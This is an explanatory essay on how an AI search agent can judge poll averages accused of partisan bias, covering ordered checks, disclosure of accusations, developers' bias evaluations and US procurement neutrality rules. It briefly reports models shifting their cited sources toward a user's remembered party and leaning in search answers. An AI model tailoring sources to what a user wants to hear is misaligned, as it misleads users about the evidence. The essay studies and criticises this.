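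With a typical error of 3 points, the Democrat's chance of winning is 43% by one calculation and 57% by the other. The race could go either way under both, so the user loses little if the agent doesn't name a leader. Reporting a tie would be less useful because it would hide the disagreement between the two sets of pollsters. Pennsylvania was in almost exactly this position in October 2024, when leaving out the aligned firms would have changed the leader in FiveThirtyEight's average.

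If aligned firms had supplied half the polls and differed from the rest by 8 points, removing them would move the average by 4 points, which is more than the usual shared error. The agent should then state the disagreement in the first sentence of its answer and give both figures.

### An order of checks

Reporting the range is the most defensible of the five rules, but an agent can often stop before it has to recompute anything. The following order starts with the checks that take the least work. It also gives a model specific steps, because general instructions to be unbiased have mostly failed.

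1. Work out exactly what the answer will claim. "The Democrat is ahead," "the Democrat is ahead by 2 points" and "the Democrat has gained 2 points" need different evidence.
2. Check whether the charge affects that claim. A complaint about a site's opinion pages doesn't affect its arithmetic, but a complaint about its choice of polls might.
3. Try to open the inputs, and save a record of where they came from.
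4. Recompute the figure without the disputed inputs.
5. Compare the result with aggregates that use different inputs or rules.
6. Decide what to tell the user.

The same order works for a source that critics accuse of leaning left. If a user asks when a governor signed a law, and the agent finds the date on Wikipedia, the charge that Wikipedia is unfair to conservatives is irrelevant. If the user asks whether the law worked, the charge is relevant, because editors chose which assessments to include. The agent should then open the sources that the article cites and set aside the disputed ones. If two other sources still support the article's claim, the dispute doesn't affect it. If the claim depends entirely on a disputed source, the agent should attribute it to that source or look for better evidence.

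When the inputs aren't available, the agent has to skip the recalculation, rely on the comparison with other aggregates, and disclose that it could not check the choice of polls. The aggregator's past accuracy is then useful as weak evidence about a figure that nobody outside the site can reproduce.

Agreement between aggregates can be misleading because they usually share inputs. Even if every poll's error were independent and equally large, the errors in an average of all twelve polls and an average of the eight unaligned ones would have a correlation of √(8/12), or about 0.82. Agreement between Sites A and B is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

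### When a quick answer can skip steps

The direction of the alleged bias can be enough to settle who is leading. In the original example, Site A shows the Democrat ahead, and critics say the site favours Republicans. If they are right, a fair average would show a bigger Democratic lead. The accusation therefore can't change who is leading, and an agent asked only for the leader can answer without investigating it.

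When the alleged lean and the lead point the same way, a short calculation shows whether to continue. Let L be the lead in the average and s the disputed polls' share of the weight. Removing those polls can erase the lead only if they themselves show an average lead of at least

L / s.

If a third of the polls are disputed and the Republican leads by 8 points, the disputed polls would have to average R+24 to account for the whole lead, and the agent would probably have noticed that. If the lead is half a point, they need to average only R+1.5. In the altered example they averaged R+2.5, which is why the leader changed.

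If the agent doesn't know the share, it can use past cases as a rough guide. The largest gap that Split Ticket found between FiveThirtyEight's average and the nonpartisan polls in any 2022 Senate race was 2.4 points. If the lead is more than about 3 points and the race has plenty of polls, the agent can reasonably skip the recalculation in a quick answer, while still mentioning the usual error. It should run all the checks when the lead is smaller, when there are few polls, or when the user plans to publish the figure or bet on it.

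A word limit can also make answers one-sided. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to reproduce a *Washington Post* test of political bias. The *Post* had found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 43.3% of its answers, and the replication got 38.0%. Without the word limit, the figure fell to 16.7%. Removing the test's other standing instructions lowered it to 9.3%, and excluding questions on fringe topics brought it to zero. An agent with room for only one sentence about a close race should therefore say that the race is too close to call, which is shorter and more accurate than giving either candidate's lead.

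### Telling the user about the accusation

An agent should mention an accusation of bias if the user asks about the site's reliability, if leaving out the disputed inputs changes the answer, or if the accusation concerns inputs the agent couldn't open. Otherwise it should usually leave the accusation out. Critics accuse nearly every prominent aggregator of bias, so an accusation alone is very weak evidence, and most readers will give it too much weight.

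One objection to leaving out a charge of bias is that the user might want to know about it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines warned models against both concealing relevant facts and emphasising some viewpoints selectively. Leaving out the charge could be concealment, but repeating it could be selective emphasis, especially if the agent repeats charges against only one side's aggregators.

The agent can mostly avoid this problem by describing what is in the average instead of what people think of the site. "This average includes four polls from Republican-aligned firms" is relevant whether or not the site's critics are right, and the user can check it.

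When the agent needs to report the charge, it should name who made it, describe the specific conduct, and give the result of its own check. It could write, "The *New York Times* objected in 2024 that RealClearPolitics includes polls other averages reject. Leaving out the four disputed polls moves the average by 1 point." This reports the objection without adopting it. Calling the site "controversial" or "widely accused of bias" would repeat the suspicion but give the reader nothing to check, and "widely" may only mean that many pages copied one article.

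If the accuser competes with the site or works for a political party, the agent should mention that too. It should include the site's reply if the reply addresses the alleged conduct, for example by listing the polls the site left out, but a general denial adds little.

An agent can check its consistency by asking whether it would treat a source accused of the opposite bias the same way. If it would cite Wikipedia for a senator's voting record without mentioning Elon Musk's complaints about the site, it shouldn't mention complaints about RealClearPolitics when citing that site's list of polls.

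### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards for political even-handedness, but these mainly cover what a model writes and give little guidance on which sources it uses. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* came closest to giving that guidance. It told models to answer factual questions with evidence from "reliable sources" and to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. Its passage on objectivity didn't explain how to recognise a reliable source or what to do when people disagree about whether a source is reliable.

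OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. The new one is organised around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar overall. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity is still the default. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

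That last rule could apply to sources. In Hagar's experiment, the models' first citations moved to the right when they had a memory that the user was a Republican. Under the new guidelines, models should also use memories to understand people's preferences, so it isn't obvious whether choosing outlets to suit a user's party is a helpful use of context or a guess at what the user wants to hear. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

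OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of political bias that does not cover how models choose sources. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

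GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias on the test than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) names the Associated Press as the source for live vote counts and Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, for registration rules and polling places. Officials eventually publish authoritative answers to both kinds of question. The page doesn't name a source for opinion polls, where no official answer exists until the election.

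Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests even-handedness by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for each party's healthcare policy. A grading model then checks whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Across 1,350 such pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's two models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, though two rivals scored higher than it did, and GPT-5's judgments of even-handedness matched its own 92% of the time.

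Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% on the same kind of test. A month later, Wilde and colleagues tested that model with web search on, and most of its non-neutral answers leaned left. A model can treat two opposing requests equally and still lean in its answers to news questions, so the high score is little reassurance that an agent will answer neutrally when it searches.

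Anthropic tested web search before the midterms with more than 600 prompts about candidates, polling and voting procedures. It measured only whether the model searched, which Opus 4.7 did 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did 95%. Anthropic could extend its paired method to sources by giving an agent the same accusation once against RealClearPolitics and once against Silver Bulletin, then comparing which checks the agent ran and what it told the user.

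### Federal procurement rules

The US government regulates political neutrality in the language models it buys. In the White House budget office memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells federal agencies to write two principles into new contracts. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

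The memo implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It doesn't govern the chatbots the public uses, and it exempts national security systems. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have begun to apply the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) set them out in an acquisition letter in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, used similar wording in a draft contract clause, quoted in a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It revised the draft in June under a new title about safeguarding data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

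The budget office's memo has no rule about which sources a model should use. It allows but does not require agencies to ask vendors whether a product cites its sources or shows where its outputs came from, and how its standing instructions handle contradictory information. The answers would help an agency learn how an agent treats a disputed average.

The two principles could still affect these rules. A developer that secretly told its agent to ignore RealClearPolitics because the site is conservative would arguably be encoding a partisan judgment, though an exclusion list that users could see might be allowed. An agent that named a leader in the altered twelve-poll race without mentioning that the polls conflict would fall short on truth-seeking.

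A proposed research standard would cover sources directly. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI*, a researcher's blog post, describes a paper in progress that defines neutrality as accurate information with transparent sources. Its authors think tests of outputs depend too much on the idea of a true neutral center, and they are examining the queries and web addresses ChatGPT produces when it searches. By their standard, an agent could answer D+2 or D+3 as long as it showed which polls it had used. It would also have to disclose every page it retrieved, because answers draw on pages they don't cite.
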